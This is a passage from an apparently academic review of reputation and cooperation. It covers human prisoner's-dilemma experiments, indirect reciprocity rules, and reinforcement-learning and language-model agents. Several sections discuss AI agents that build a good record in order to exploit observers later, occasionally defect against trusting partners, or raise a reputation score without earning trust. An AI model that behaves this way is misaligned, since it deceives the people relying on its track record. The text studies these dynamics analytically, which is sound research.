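Unlike the experimenters in the lending game, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) planted no committed types in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Students played 20 or 30 repeated games, each with a new partner and a known length of four or eight rounds. Each player earned 51 points per round for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection.

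In the "easy" game, defecting on a cooperator earned 63 points and cooperating with a defector earned 22. In the "difficult" game, these payoffs were 87 and 5. In units of the 12-point difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, the gain from defecting on a cooperator is 1 in the easy game and 3 in the difficult one, as in the worked example above.

Embrey and colleagues summarise each game by how much a player must trust the partner. Suppose the partner either always defects or cooperates until somebody defects. Cooperating in the same conditional way is better than always defecting if the probability of a cooperative partner is above

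L / (H − 1 + L − g)

where H is the number of rounds, g the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and L the loss from cooperating with a defector. A longer game lowers this threshold because cooperation can pay off in more rounds, while the loss from a bad partner occurs only once.

| Game | Trust needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
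|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The middle two rows are the most informative because the researchers chose the payoffs so that both games need the same trust, although one is twice as long. Over the whole experiment, first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two games. If people cooperated in long games because they couldn't reason back through so many rounds, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. The students evidently took later rounds into account mainly for what they could earn in them.

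Over time, more of them also used a threshold strategy, which cooperates with a cooperative partner up to a chosen round and defects from then on. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved one round earlier with every ten games. Backward induction thus seems to operate, but very slowly and through experience.

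As players gain experience, they cooperate more in the first round, but cooperation breaks down earlier in the game, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. In the easy eight-round game, overall cooperation rose from 48% in the first game to 61% in the eighth and then fell to 52% in the thirtieth. A researcher who stopped after eight games would have concluded that people learn to cooperate.

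Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games to see how play would develop. First-round cooperation stayed above 80% in the easy eight-round game but quickly fell below 10% in the other three. When the simulated students from the easy eight-round game played the difficult one, overall cooperation fell below 10% within 50 games. Removing the most cooperative students made cooperation unravel faster, as the tit-for-tat model of Kreps and colleagues predicts, but the effect was limited.

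#### Imitation or simple expectation?

A player might cooperate until late in the game without pretending to be another type. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, tested this with a version of the game in which one player moves first in each round. Subjects played five repeated games, then five more with new partners. In the second five, the first mover could see how the second mover had behaved in the first five. Subjects hadn't known that their earlier behavior would be shown, so they had no reason to build a record for later partners to see.

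Cooperation increased once players' records were revealed. It should have fallen if it depended on passing for a tit-for-tat player, because the records exposed the imitators. First movers became more trusting when they saw a good record, but not less trusting when they saw a bad one. Cox and colleagues propose that people guess how long a partner will keep cooperating and stop cooperating themselves when the risk outweighs the gain. In their model, a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to defect in any round will cooperate until the second-to-last round.

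This is good evidence against the strict version of the reputation story, but it doesn't rule out reputation building. The record did not expose a subject who had cooperated to the end in all five games. In a study by Reuben and Suetens that Cox and colleagues review, subjects could make their choice depend on whether the round was the last. Between a third and two thirds of the second movers who cooperated did so for reputation, cooperating with a cooperator except in the last round. By contrast, Kagel and McGee found no sign of anyone trying to pass for an irrational player in the messages that two-person teams exchanged while deciding how to play. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and to defect one round earlier.

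Subjects may therefore act as though they were investing in a reputation without having any particular type in mind. This has little effect on the investment condition, which depends only on what a partner will do after a betrayal, but it matters a great deal when judging whether anybody is being misled.

### Training an agent not to look ahead

If foresight makes imitation worthwhile, a designer could try to remove it by training an agent on the reward from each act alone. With d = 0, the right-hand side of the investment condition is zero, so the agent exploits whenever doing so increases its immediate reward. The best argument for this training is that the agent's conduct would then reveal its preferences. An ordinary borrower trained this way would default on the first loan, so a single repayment would prove that a borrower preferred to repay. Agents would no longer build a long good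 record and then exploit observers when the observers have most at stake.

An agent that stops looking ahead also loses its reason to repay loans. With Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs and no homemade prior, a lender who expects every ordinary borrower to default at once would lose 54 on average by making the first loan, so it refuses. Borrowers who would have repaid then get no loans either, and lenders never find out who they are. To restore lending, a designer would have to change the immediate payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than 90 for each default.

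It is also seriously doubtful that training of this kind would remove reputation building. Suppose observers trust the agent whenever it honoured in the previous round, and the agent repeats its last act nine times in ten while keeping a running average of the immediate reward from each act. When it honours, it has usually honoured the round before, so observers trust it, and honouring earns 0.9 on average with the trust game's payoffs. When it exploits, it has usually exploited the round before, so observers refuse, and exploiting earns only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 on average. The agent therefore learns a higher value for honouring, although training never credits an act with a later reward.

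This happens whenever the agent repeats itself more than two thirds of the time. The designer can prevent it by having the agent keep separate averages for rounds that follow an honoured act and rounds that follow an exploitation. The agent would then find that, after an honoured act, exploiting earns 2 and honouring earns 1. Whether a myopic objective leads to myopic behaviour therefore depends on what else the agent tracks.

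An agent doesn't need to look ahead to benefit from a good impression if the reward is immediate, as when a human judge rewards each act partly for what it suggests about the agent's character. The selfish person who helped in public because being seen was worth 2.23 units didn't need to look ahead either. Shortening an agent's planning horizon removes the incentive to look good only when the reward for the impression comes later than the act.

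The designer must also decide what counts as one act. The simulated students of Embrey and colleagues learned only from past games and never gave up a payoff in one game to influence the next. But they chose each strategy by what it would earn over a whole game, and in the easy eight-round game that was enough to keep most of them cooperating at the start. An agent trained on whole conversations or whole tasks would likewise still have a reason to build a reputation within each one. A direct test would train otherwise identical agents with and without credit for later rounds, and compare how each treats observers who remember and observers who don't.

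## Reputation passed on to third parties

In most of the models so far, only the planner had a reputation to look after. In a community, everyone is both planner and observer. People meet strangers they will never meet again, but how they treat one stranger affects how others treat them later. Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when people help those known to have helped others.

### Image scoring

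In the standard model, the donation game, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, both get 0, so a donor who plays only once does best to refuse.

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) gives every player a public image score, which starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps and falls by 1 when the player refuses. A player's strategy is the lowest score, k, that a recipient must have to get help. In one simulation with 100 players, helping added 1 to the recipient's payoff and took 0.1 from the helper's. Each player took part in an average of 2.5 donations per generation, and players with higher payoffs left more offspring. After 166 generations, everyone used k = 0, the strictest strategy that still helps a newcomer.

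Cooperation depends on how often donors know the recipient's record. In a simpler version of the model, a player's score is "good" if their latest act was to help and "bad" if it was to refuse. Donors know a recipient's score with probability q. Discriminators refuse recipients they know to be bad and help everyone else, including those whose score they don't know.

Suppose everyone else is a discriminator. A good recipient always gets help, while a bad one gets it with probability 1 − q. A good score is therefore worth q × b each time its owner is a recipient. Players are equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, so in a long game they are recipients once, on average, before their next turn as donor. Helping costs c and brings an expected q × b, so it pays if

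q > c / b

When help is worth b = 1 to the recipient and costs the donor c = 0.1, donors must know more than one record in ten. If helping costs 0.5, they must know more than half. In a short game, donors have fewer chances to benefit from a good score, and Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c) / (bq − c), where q is the fraction of records donors know. At a cost of 0.1, the average must exceed about 1.2 rounds if donors know every record, 3 if they know one in five, and 21 if they know 11%.

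Cooperation based on reputation is harder to sustain in large groups. When about ten onlookers saw each donation, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20 but only 18% in groups of 100.

Even when the condition holds, cooperation may not last. Without defectors, players who help everyone do as well as discriminators, so they can become more common by chance. Once discriminators make up less than c / (bq) of the population, or 10% in the example with full information, defectors can invade. Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations went through this cycle repeatedly.

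### Why refusing a bad player is costly

The benefit of helping, q × b, is the same whoever the recipient is. With full information, a discriminator who refuses to help a bad player saves 0.1 but loses an expected 1, because the refusal makes the discriminator bad too. A player who cares about its image should therefore help bad players as well. In *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) concluded that image scoring is not in an individual's own interest. In their simulations, it survived only if chance strongly affected which strategies spread or if helping reduced the helper's payoff very little.

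If all players protect their own scores by helping players with bad scores, a bad score no longer has any consequence. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated players who considered only their own scores, fewer than 0.1% of encounters led to help.

This problem doesn't arise while everyone is good, because nobody has to refuse anyone. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) showed in *A tale of two defectors* that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once players make errors. Suppose all players are discriminators who know every record, and 1% of intended help fails. A player is good after donating only if the recipient was good and the help succeeded, so the share of good players shrinks by 1% each round, in which everyone donates once. After 69 rounds, only half are good, and eventually almost none are.

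Brandt and Sigmund (2005) defend image scoring in *Indirect reciprocity, image scoring, and moral hazard*. They found that a stable mix of discriminators and unconditional helpers can keep defectors out if players' social networks change over time.

### Judging an act by its recipient

The usual remedy is to excuse donors who refuse to help recipients with bad reputations. An assessment rule determines whether a community scores an observed act as good or bad. The table shows four common rules, as Smit and Santos (2024) describe them in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*.

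| Rule | Helps a good player | Refuses a good player | Helps a bad player | Refuses a bad player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under simple standing, a donor who meets a bad recipient is judged good whether or not it helps, so it does better by not helping. Under stern judging, it is judged good only if it refuses to help. Under both rules, punishing bad recipients is now in the donor's own interest. With the same 1% of failures, a donor becomes bad only by failing to help a good recipient, and about 99% of players are good at any time. Shunning has the same problem with errors as image scoring, because a donor who meets a bad recipient is judged bad whatever it does.

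A rule can also use the donor's own previous score. This creates eight situations to judge, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. Players can also choose among 16 ways of acting on the scores, which makes 4,096 combinations. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched these in *How should we define goodness?* (2004) and *The leading eight* (2006), and found eight that sustain cooperation and keep out defectors when everyone agrees on the scores.

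Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, list what these eight have in common:

- Players who help a good player are good, even if they were bad before.
- Players who refuse a good player are bad.
- Good players who refuse a bad player stay good.

These principles settle five of the eight situations. The other three are a good player helping a bad one, a bad player helping a bad one, and a bad player refusing to help a bad one. Each can count as good or bad, which gives the eight rules. Simple standing and stern judging are among them, but image scoring and shunning are not, because under both a good player who refuses to help a bad one gets a bad reputation.

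### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that one observer judges each act and everybody adopts the verdict. If people judge for themselves, one mistake can lead to others. Suppose Ann mistakenly thinks that Ben refused to help someone good, and later refuses to help Ben. She thinks she has punished a bad player, but everyone else sees her refuse a good one and considers her bad. When Carl then refuses to help Ann, she considers him bad, while the others approve.

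Stern judging suffers most from this. Two observers who see the same act reach the same verdict if they agree about the recipient and neither or both misperceive the act, or if they disagree about the recipient and exactly one misperceives it. If a is the probability that they agree about the recipient and ε is the probability of misperceiving an act, they agree about the donor with probability

½ + (1 − 2ε)² × (a − ½)

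When observers consider the recipient's score and err 5% of the time, their agreement falls from 1 to 0.905, then to 0.83, and to 0.56 after ten rounds of judgments. It eventually falls to one half, the level expected from coin tosses, and lower error rates only delay this. Under image scoring, agreement stays at 0.905 because observers ignore the recipient's score, so their earlier disagreements don't affect later judgments. Considering the recipient's score lets observers excuse justified refusals, but it also makes each judgment depend on earlier ones.

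Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) found this trade-off in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, which simulates what happens if people adopt language models' judgments. With public scores and benefits five times the cost, cooperation was about 0.96 under stern judging, 0.75 under simple standing, 0.51 under image scoring and 0.24 under shunning. With private scores, a rule close to stern judging led to almost no cooperation, while one close to image scoring still supported a moderate amount. The simulated players could not choose a strategy based on their own scores, which Leimar and Hammerstein thought would undermine image scoring.

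*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested all eight leading rules. In the simulations, 50 players each saw 90% of donations and misperceived 5% of those they saw. Players could follow the leading rule being tested, always help or always refuse, and they tended to copy more successful players. Schmid and colleagues repeated the test with scores from −5 to 5. An act judged good adds 1, an act judged bad subtracts 1, and anyone with a score of at least 0 counts as good. The last two columns show how much of the time players followed the leading rule.

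| Leading rule | Good player helps a bad one | Bad player helps a bad one | Bad player refuses a bad one | Two labels | Graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30% | Over 80% |
| Consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89% | Over 80% |
| Staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 24% | Over 80% |
| Judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50% | Almost 70% |
| The other four | Varies | Varies | Good | Under 1% | Low |

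A rule can be common without producing much cooperation. With two labels, players who followed "judging" came to see everyone as bad and helped nobody. Consistent standing did best, but even under that rule the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%.

The last four rules, which include simple standing and stern judging, fail even with graded scores. Under these rules, a bad player's refusal to help another bad player counts as good, so defectors earn good scores from one another. Schmid and colleagues call such rules gullible.

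#### What gossip and graded scores restore

Gossip can make people's opinions agree again. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment in which gossip greatly changed people's beliefs and aligned their behaviour, even though they had all seen the same events. They suggest that rules that fail with private opinions may sustain full cooperation if people discuss what they know. Even if the shared opinion is wrong, everyone acts on it, which prevents the chain of disagreements that began with Ann.

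Graded scores keep a few misperceptions from doing much harm, even when observers don't discuss players' reputations. A player with a score of 5 counts as bad only after receiving six more bad marks than good ones. Under the L1, consistent standing or staying norm, cooperation remained at about 85% even when observers misperceived one act in ten.

Finer scores aren't always better, because the same buffer also protects defectors. Cooperation was highest with an intermediate number of levels, and the use of consistent standing fell from 89% to 46% when a third level was added to the original two. A planner with a score of 5 could refuse five good recipients in a row and still count as good. The only defectors in the simulations were players who always refuse, not ones who build up a score so they can refuse later.

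### When names are free

All these rules assume that people keep the same name. On many websites, anyone with a bad record can open a new account. Nowak and Sigmund's discriminators did best by giving strangers the benefit of the doubt, but a defector who can change names can become a stranger again after every refusal to help.

Suppose everyone can see the record attached to a name, and donors refuse to help newcomers with probability d. A player who helps loses c and gains b the next time it is a recipient. A player who refuses to help and then changes its name loses nothing and expects to gain (1 − d) × b. Helping is at least as good as changing names if d is at least c / b, the same ratio as before. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, donors must turn away at least one newcomer in ten, and these refusals must not harm the donors' reputations under the assessment rule.

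Honest newcomers bear this burden too. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe it as paying dues. They prove that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium can sustain much more cooperation than one in which newcomers pay dues. An entry fee can replace the dues, but it keeps out people who would gain too little to justify paying it. Friedman and Resnick also propose giving each person one free, irreplaceable pseudonym, which would let a community trust newcomers without knowing who they are.

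### Scores and beliefs about type

An image score comes from applying an assessment rule to a record of past actions, while a belief about type also depends on what observers believed beforehand and how likely each type was to take those actions. Helping when everyone expected both types to help therefore raises the donor's image score without changing anyone's belief about the donor's type. A score can also matter when nobody doubts anyone's type, as the convention of refusing exploiters does in the endless trust game.

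Scores and beliefs can still lead people to act the same way. Suppose a reliable type helps with probability 0.8 and an unreliable type with probability 0.2, whatever happened before. Each act of help multiplies the odds that a player is reliable by 4, and each refusal divides them by 4. The belief then depends only on the number of helpful acts minus the number of refusals, which is Nowak and Sigmund's image score. If observers start with a belief of 0.5 and help anyone who is at least as likely as not to be reliable, they act like players with k = 0. If they start at 0.2, they act like players with k = 1.

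This match holds only if types stay fixed and help is exactly as informative as refusal. In the earlier example of public help, a kind person helped with probability 0.9 and a selfish one with probability 0.7. With these probabilities, one refusal outweighs four acts of help, so a score that counts them equally rates people too highly.

The same comparison helps explain which of the leading eight are gullible. If reliable and unreliable players would both refuse a bad recipient, the refusal is no evidence about the donor, and an observer's belief should not change. The first four rules in the table accordingly leave the donor's reputation as it was, good or bad, whereas the gullible rules turn a bad donor good for refusing, even though any defector would also refuse.

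Distrust of newcomers can also come from beliefs rather than a convention. Suppose nine in ten people who join a website are honest and keep one name, while each dishonest person goes through ten names. Every 100 people then create 190 names, 90 of which belong to honest people, so the chance that a new name belongs to an honest person is 0.47.

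## Reinforcement-learning agents that play under reputation

The simulated players who followed image scoring or one of the leading eight rules started with a complete strategy and switched by copying others who did better. A reinforcement-learning agent has to build its strategy from experience. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards those that have brought more. The value of a good reputation is hard to discover this way, because helping lowers the donor's reward immediately, while the benefit comes later and from someone else.

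Credit assignment is the task of tracing a reward back to the acts that produced it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) calls the version that arises with reputation the influence attribution problem. A gift changes how the recipient rates the donor, and that rating changes what later partners give. Those partners are also rated for what they give, which may affect how the donor treats them. The number of these paths of influence multiplies with every meeting.

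Even with better record-keeping, a good label benefits an agent only if others already respond to labels. When all the agents start out acting more or less at random, a donor who helps loses c and gets nothing for the good label. Each agent correctly learns to refuse, and once everyone refuses, labels have no effect on how anyone is treated.

### Learners that settle on defection

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, showed how serious this is. They used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each act a in each situation s. After each act it adjusts the entry:

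Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor and β sets how fast the agent learns. Later rewards enter through the term with the maximum. If a good label makes the next situation more valuable, the update credits part of that value to the act that earned the label. This requires the situation to include the agent's own label. Anastassacos and colleagues describe the situation as the partner's label only, but the strategies they report depend on both labels, so their program presumably tracked both.

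In their game, two agents meet at random and each decides whether to give up 1 unit of reward so that the other gains b. A central judge then labels both by stern judging, under which agents earn a good label by helping good partners and refusing to help bad ones. With b = 5 and a population that already helps only good partners, an agent with a good label receives 5 more in its next meeting than one with a bad label. With their discount factor γ of 0.99, helping a good partner is worth 0.99 × 5 − 1 = 3.95 more than refusing. If nobody responds to labels, helping is worth 1 less than refusing.

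Ten learners played 10,000 episodes of 200 meetings each. At b = 5, they cooperated hardly more under stern judging than under a rule that labels everyone bad. Evolutionary models predict cooperation of 70% or more for the same group size. Even at b = 10, cooperation reached only about 40%. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under stern judging, and the learners reliably converged on it.

The first remedy was to add agents that never learn and help only partners with good labels. At b = 5, cooperation rose sharply once these agents made up 20% of the population. This threshold is roughly as expected. If two of a learner's nine possible partners respond to labels and the rest always refuse, a good label is worth 2/9 × 5 = 1.11 in the next meeting, just more than the 1 the learner gives up by helping. With only one such partner, it is worth 0.56. The learners also came to help only partners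 with good labels, since they would have lost their own good labels by helping everyone.

The second remedy changed each agent's reward to a mixture of what it earned and what its strategy would earn against a copy of itself. Defecting against a copy earns 0 and cooperating earns b − 1, so the mixture directly favours cooperation. Cooperation rose to at most 75%, because agents disagreed about what the labels meant. Under stern judging, a population can also cooperate by helping only those labelled "bad". Helping a bad partner earns a bad label, so everyone stays bad and gets help. Some learners adopted this convention and others the usual one, and the two kinds failed to cooperate consistently. Combining the mixed reward with 5% planted agents raised cooperation to at least 90%.

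The agents found it harder to agree without the central judge. Anastassacos and colleagues had a randomly chosen third agent assign the labels, with no reward for judging well. Even when half the population was planted agents, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding the mixed reward raised cooperation to 80%, and in about three quarters of cases the learners' judgments then matched image scoring rather than stern judging.

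Smit and Santos later divided the population into a majority and a minority and let the rules for judging reputation take group membership into account. They found that a defecting majority leads the minority to defect, but not the reverse, and that fewer rules lead independent learners to fair cooperation than equilibrium analysis suggests. In *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Reputation and Cooperation in Human Groups*, McKee and colleagues (2021) gave agents an intrinsic motivation for reputation, in addition to the game's own rewards. Like the human groups in the same study, these agents cooperated when they could identify one another but not when everyone was anonymous.

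### Making a good rating part of the reward

In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted agents to learn to judge one another without a fixed rule or planted agents. Their method, LR2, places 400 agents on a grid, where each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T > 1 and the cooperator gets S < 0.

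Each agent has two small neural networks. One sees the agent's own reputation and its neighbours' reputations and chooses whether to cooperate. The other sees what the neighbours did and gives each a rating between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation P is a running average of the ratings it receives. The first network learns from a reward that depends on this reputation:

reward = w × payoff + (1 − w) × P × payoff

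With w = 0.6, an agent with a perfect reputation keeps its whole payoff and one with a reputation of 0 keeps 60% of it. The rating network learns from whether a neighbour treats the rater better or worse than its other neighbours do, with a penalty for disagreeing with others' ratings. (As printed, the formula adds these differences over all the neighbours, which always gives zero, so the program presumably uses them one neighbour at a time.)

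This change to the reward largely removes the problem of delayed credit. At T = 1.3 and S = −0.33, an agent with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 3 − 0.33 = 2.67 by cooperating and 3.9 by defecting. If its reputation is 0 when it defects and 1 when it cooperates, w = 0.6 cuts the 3.9 to 2.34, which is less than 2.67, so cooperation is better even for an agent that never looks ahead. With only two cooperating neighbours, defection is still better, yielding 1.56 compared with 1.34 for cooperation. This fits the pattern on the grid, where cooperators survived by forming clusters.

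The same arithmetic gives the number of cooperating neighbours an agent needs at other weights. The last column shows the cooperation that Ren and colleagues measured at T = 1.3.

| Weight w | Payoff kept at zero reputation | Cooperating neighbours needed | Measured cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 3 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 4 | 0.15 |

The number of cooperating neighbours an agent needs does not fully explain the level of cooperation. At T = 1.37 an agent needs three at both w = 0.5 and w = 0.6, yet cooperation was 0.92 at w = 0.5 and 0.15 at w = 0.6. The designer's choice of w therefore has a large effect even when this number stays the same.

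An ablation, which removes part of a system to see what it contributes, supports the same conclusion. Ren and colleagues kept both networks but set w to 1, so agents could see reputations without being rewarded for them. In a simpler baseline, agents saw only their neighbours' past acts. In a mild prisoner's dilemma (T = 1.1, S = −0.1), cooperation was 0.00 in the baseline, 0.95 when agents could see reputations and 1.00 under the full method. In a harder one (T = 1.3, S = −0.3), the figures were 0.00, 0.00 and 0.98. Information about reputation is therefore enough for cooperation when temptation is weak, but agents also need the altered reward when temptation is strong.

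Learning to judge seems to matter less. When the researchers replaced the learned ratings with plain image scoring, cooperation at T = 1.3 fell from 0.82 to 0.80. Simple standing did worse than the learned ratings at this temptation but better at T = 1.37, where cooperation was 0.37 compared with 0.15 for the learned ratings. Stern judging produced no cooperation. Ren and colleagues say that fixed rules generally do worse than their method. That holds for most of these comparisons, but not for simple standing at the strongest temptation.

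Cooperation also depended on nearly all agents having the altered reward. At T = 1.3, it fell from 0.82 to 0.35 when 10% of agents were rewarded only for their payoffs, and to zero when 30% were. Cooperation vanished too when each agent had eight neighbours instead of four.

Lin and colleagues object that the method assumes what it is supposed to demonstrate, that a better reputation is worth having. They also report that the published code by default adds four times the reputation to the payoff instead of multiplying the payoff by reputation. This would be a much stronger incentive. The weights of 0.5 to 0.7 in the paper's own sensitivity test suggest that at least those runs used the printed formula, but the objection holds for either version.

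### Tracing the reward through other agents

Lin and colleagues changed how the agent learns from its reward without changing the reward itself. In their donation game, a donor gives any amount a between 0 and 1. The donor loses a and the recipient gains 10a. The recipient then adds a rating between 0 and 1 to the donor's public record. The learner has one network for giving and one for rating, and maximises only its own total payoff. Its opponents follow fixed rules and already respond to reputation.

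Suppose giving 0.10 more raises the recipient's rating of the donor by 0.08, which raises the donor's reputation by 0.02, which makes the next partner give 0.01 more. The donor gives up 0.10 and gets 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 back, so it gains overall if a second partner responds as well. With ordinary methods, the learner has to detect that extra 0.01 among gifts that vary for many other reasons. The reciprocity gradient instead multiplies the sensitivities along the chain (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 10 = 1) and sums the products over every path by which an act can affect the learner's later payoffs.

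To do this, the learner needs to know how its opponents respond. It plays some real episodes and from these fits a model of how each opponent gives and rates. Then it replays the same sequence of meetings with the models in place of the opponents, and uses automatic differentiation, the standard technique for training neural networks, to calculate how a small change in each of its own parameters would affect its total payoff.

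In the main test, the learner faced two opponents. One never gave anything, and the other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were high. To do well, the learner had to give only to the second and rate it highly enough to keep it generous. The baselines were three standard methods (DPG, DDPG and TD3), which estimate the value of actions from sampled rewards. The table gives payoffs as a percentage of what the learner would get from full cooperation with every opponent willing to cooperate.

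| Opponents | Reciprocity gradient | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional giver and defector | 99% | 80% |
| The same, but each pair meets only once in each role | 80% | 69% |
| Two players who follow simple standing | 93% | 12% |
| "Proud" giver and defector | 104% | 106% |

In the first row, the new method learned to distinguish between partners in all 20 runs, and the baselines in none of their 30. The baselines gave every partner the same amount, which Lin and colleagues describe as close to nothing in one place and close to the maximum in another. LR2 did no better in the same game.

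The baselines in the last two rows had only 15 rounds of training, compared with 125 in the first two. This may explain the poor result in the third row, which otherwise looks like the clearest case of failed credit assignment because the learner only has to give generously to everyone. The "proud" giver in the last row considers only its own reputation, so the learner gains nothing from having a good one. The learners in that row must have given very little to earn such high payoffs, since giving the maximum to everyone could have earned at most 89%, although Lin and colleagues attribute the payoffs to constant cooperation.

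In the ablation in the second row, each pair can meet only once in each role. The learner still treats partners differently in six runs out of seven, but it gives everybody the same rating in all seven. Under this limit, a rating the learner gives has to pass through more people before it affects the learner's own payoff. The measured effect of the rating network on payoff was about a fifth as large as before, evidently too weak to learn from. An agent may learn to look after its own reputation without learning to rate others informatively.

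Lin and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from tracing the reward through other agents, not from modelling opponents, because the method did equally well, at 99%, with learned models and with the opponents' true rules. This result shows that the learned models were accurate enough, but it doesn't separate the two effects, because the baselines neither traced rewards through other agents nor modelled opponents. A fairer comparison would give a baseline the same models to practise on and let it learn from sampled rewards. Good models were also sometimes hard to learn. Against two stern judges, the learner came to discriminate in seven runs out of ten, but only after 100 episodes of acting at random to see how the opponents responded. When it fitted the models only to its ordinary play, it succeeded in one run in three.

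An agent that has learned the benefits of a good reputation may still defect. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation scores 3 and defecting against a cooperator scores 5, the learner averaged 3.62 against two stern judges by occasionally defecting against partners in good standing. If those partners always cooperated, it must have defected in about 31% of rounds. This behaviour resembles that of the patient planner in Li and Pei's model, which honours trust only as often as it needs to.

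The method assumes one learner among opponents who already reward a good reputation, so it addresses only the first of the two obstacles. If the opponents were all beginners whose gifts did not depend on reputation, one link in the chain would be zero, and the calculation would correctly show that giving would not benefit the learner. Nobody has yet shown that a whole population of such learners would start to cooperate, and Lin and colleagues make no claim about that case.

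### A belief to influence or a score that pays?

Unlike a planner that solves an interactive POMDP, none of these learning agents keeps an explicit estimate of what an observer believes about it. The Q-learner has a table of what each act has earned under each label, and Ren and colleagues' agents have learned which choices go with high rewards at given reputations. The agent in the reciprocity gradient comes closest, because it predicts how each opponent's gifts and ratings will change with a record. But its models only connect one observable quantity to another. The opponents mechanically applied a formula, and the models would have been the same if the opponents had instead inferred something about the learner's character.

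A network might still learn to represent beliefs without being designed to. These experiments cannot show whether this happens, because everyone sees the same labels or reputations, so what a partner thinks of the agent never differs from the agent's score. An experiment would have to separate the two, for instance by having partners respond to what they had seen themselves while a public score was also kept. During training, exactly the acts that a future partner watched would count towards the score. The test would add acts that count although the next partner is not watching, and acts that the partner watches but that do not count. An agent that had learned only that a higher score brings reward would help in the first case and refuse in the second, whereas an agent that tracked what its partner knew would do the opposite.

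An agent could pass this test just by learning that helping while watched brings more reward. A harder version would vary how the partner interprets the act. For example, a partner who wrongly thinks that the recipient is a defector would excuse a refusal that others condemn. An agent that models its partner's beliefs should infer that it can refuse in front of this partner without hurting its reputation, even if it has never met this combination before. Researchers could also look inside the network for a quantity that matches the partner's belief, alter it, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly.

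Anastassacos and colleagues, Ren and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues ran no test of this kind. Their results are consistent with agents that have learned the value of a score, and give no reason to assume anything more. The difference would matter if the score differed from people's opinions. An agent that values only the score would use a trick that raised it but fooled nobody, while an agent that tracked beliefs would recognize that the trick gained it nothing.

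## Language-model agents that build and use reputations

The reinforcement learners had to discover the value of a good reputation for themselves, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of human writing about trust, gossip and betrayal before it plays its first game. If it then helps a stranger, it may have inferred that a good reputation will benefit it, or it may be repeating what people in such texts usually do.

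In a typical experiment, a program runs several copies of a model as separate agents. It shows each copy the rules in ordinary language, a goal, a record of its past rounds and whatever it is meant to know about its partner. The copy replies with an action and a short reason. The program then calculates the payoffs, adds the result to the record and starts the next round. The model doesn't change between rounds, so an agent can learn only from the text it sees.

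Researchers have more control over language-model agents than they ever have over people. They decide exactly what each agent knows about the others, and they can rerun the same game with one sentence of the prompt changed. But the prompt's wording can also produce behaviour that looks like strategy. An agent that protects its reputation after being told to maximise its long-run payoff has followed that instruction well, but might not protect its reputation without it.

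In an early study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had successive generations of agents play donation games. Cooperation could emerge, but Zhu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) that it depended on favourable starting conditions and that the study covered few models. The games also had a fixed length, so purely strategic players would not have cooperated. *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* (2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents score one another after meetings and gossip, and use the scores to decide whom to stay connected to. According to Zhu and colleagues, its designers included altruistic agents from the start. Cooperation in both studies may therefore owe little to the agents' interest in their own reputations.

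### Gossip among selfish agents

Zhu and colleagues told every agent that it was self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and that only its own expected payoff counted. In their donation game, helping costs the donor 1 and brings the recipient 5. Nine copies of the same model meet in 36 pairs, each pair only once, so a recipient can never repay its donor. Each agent is the donor four times, and each time it is the recipient in its next meeting.

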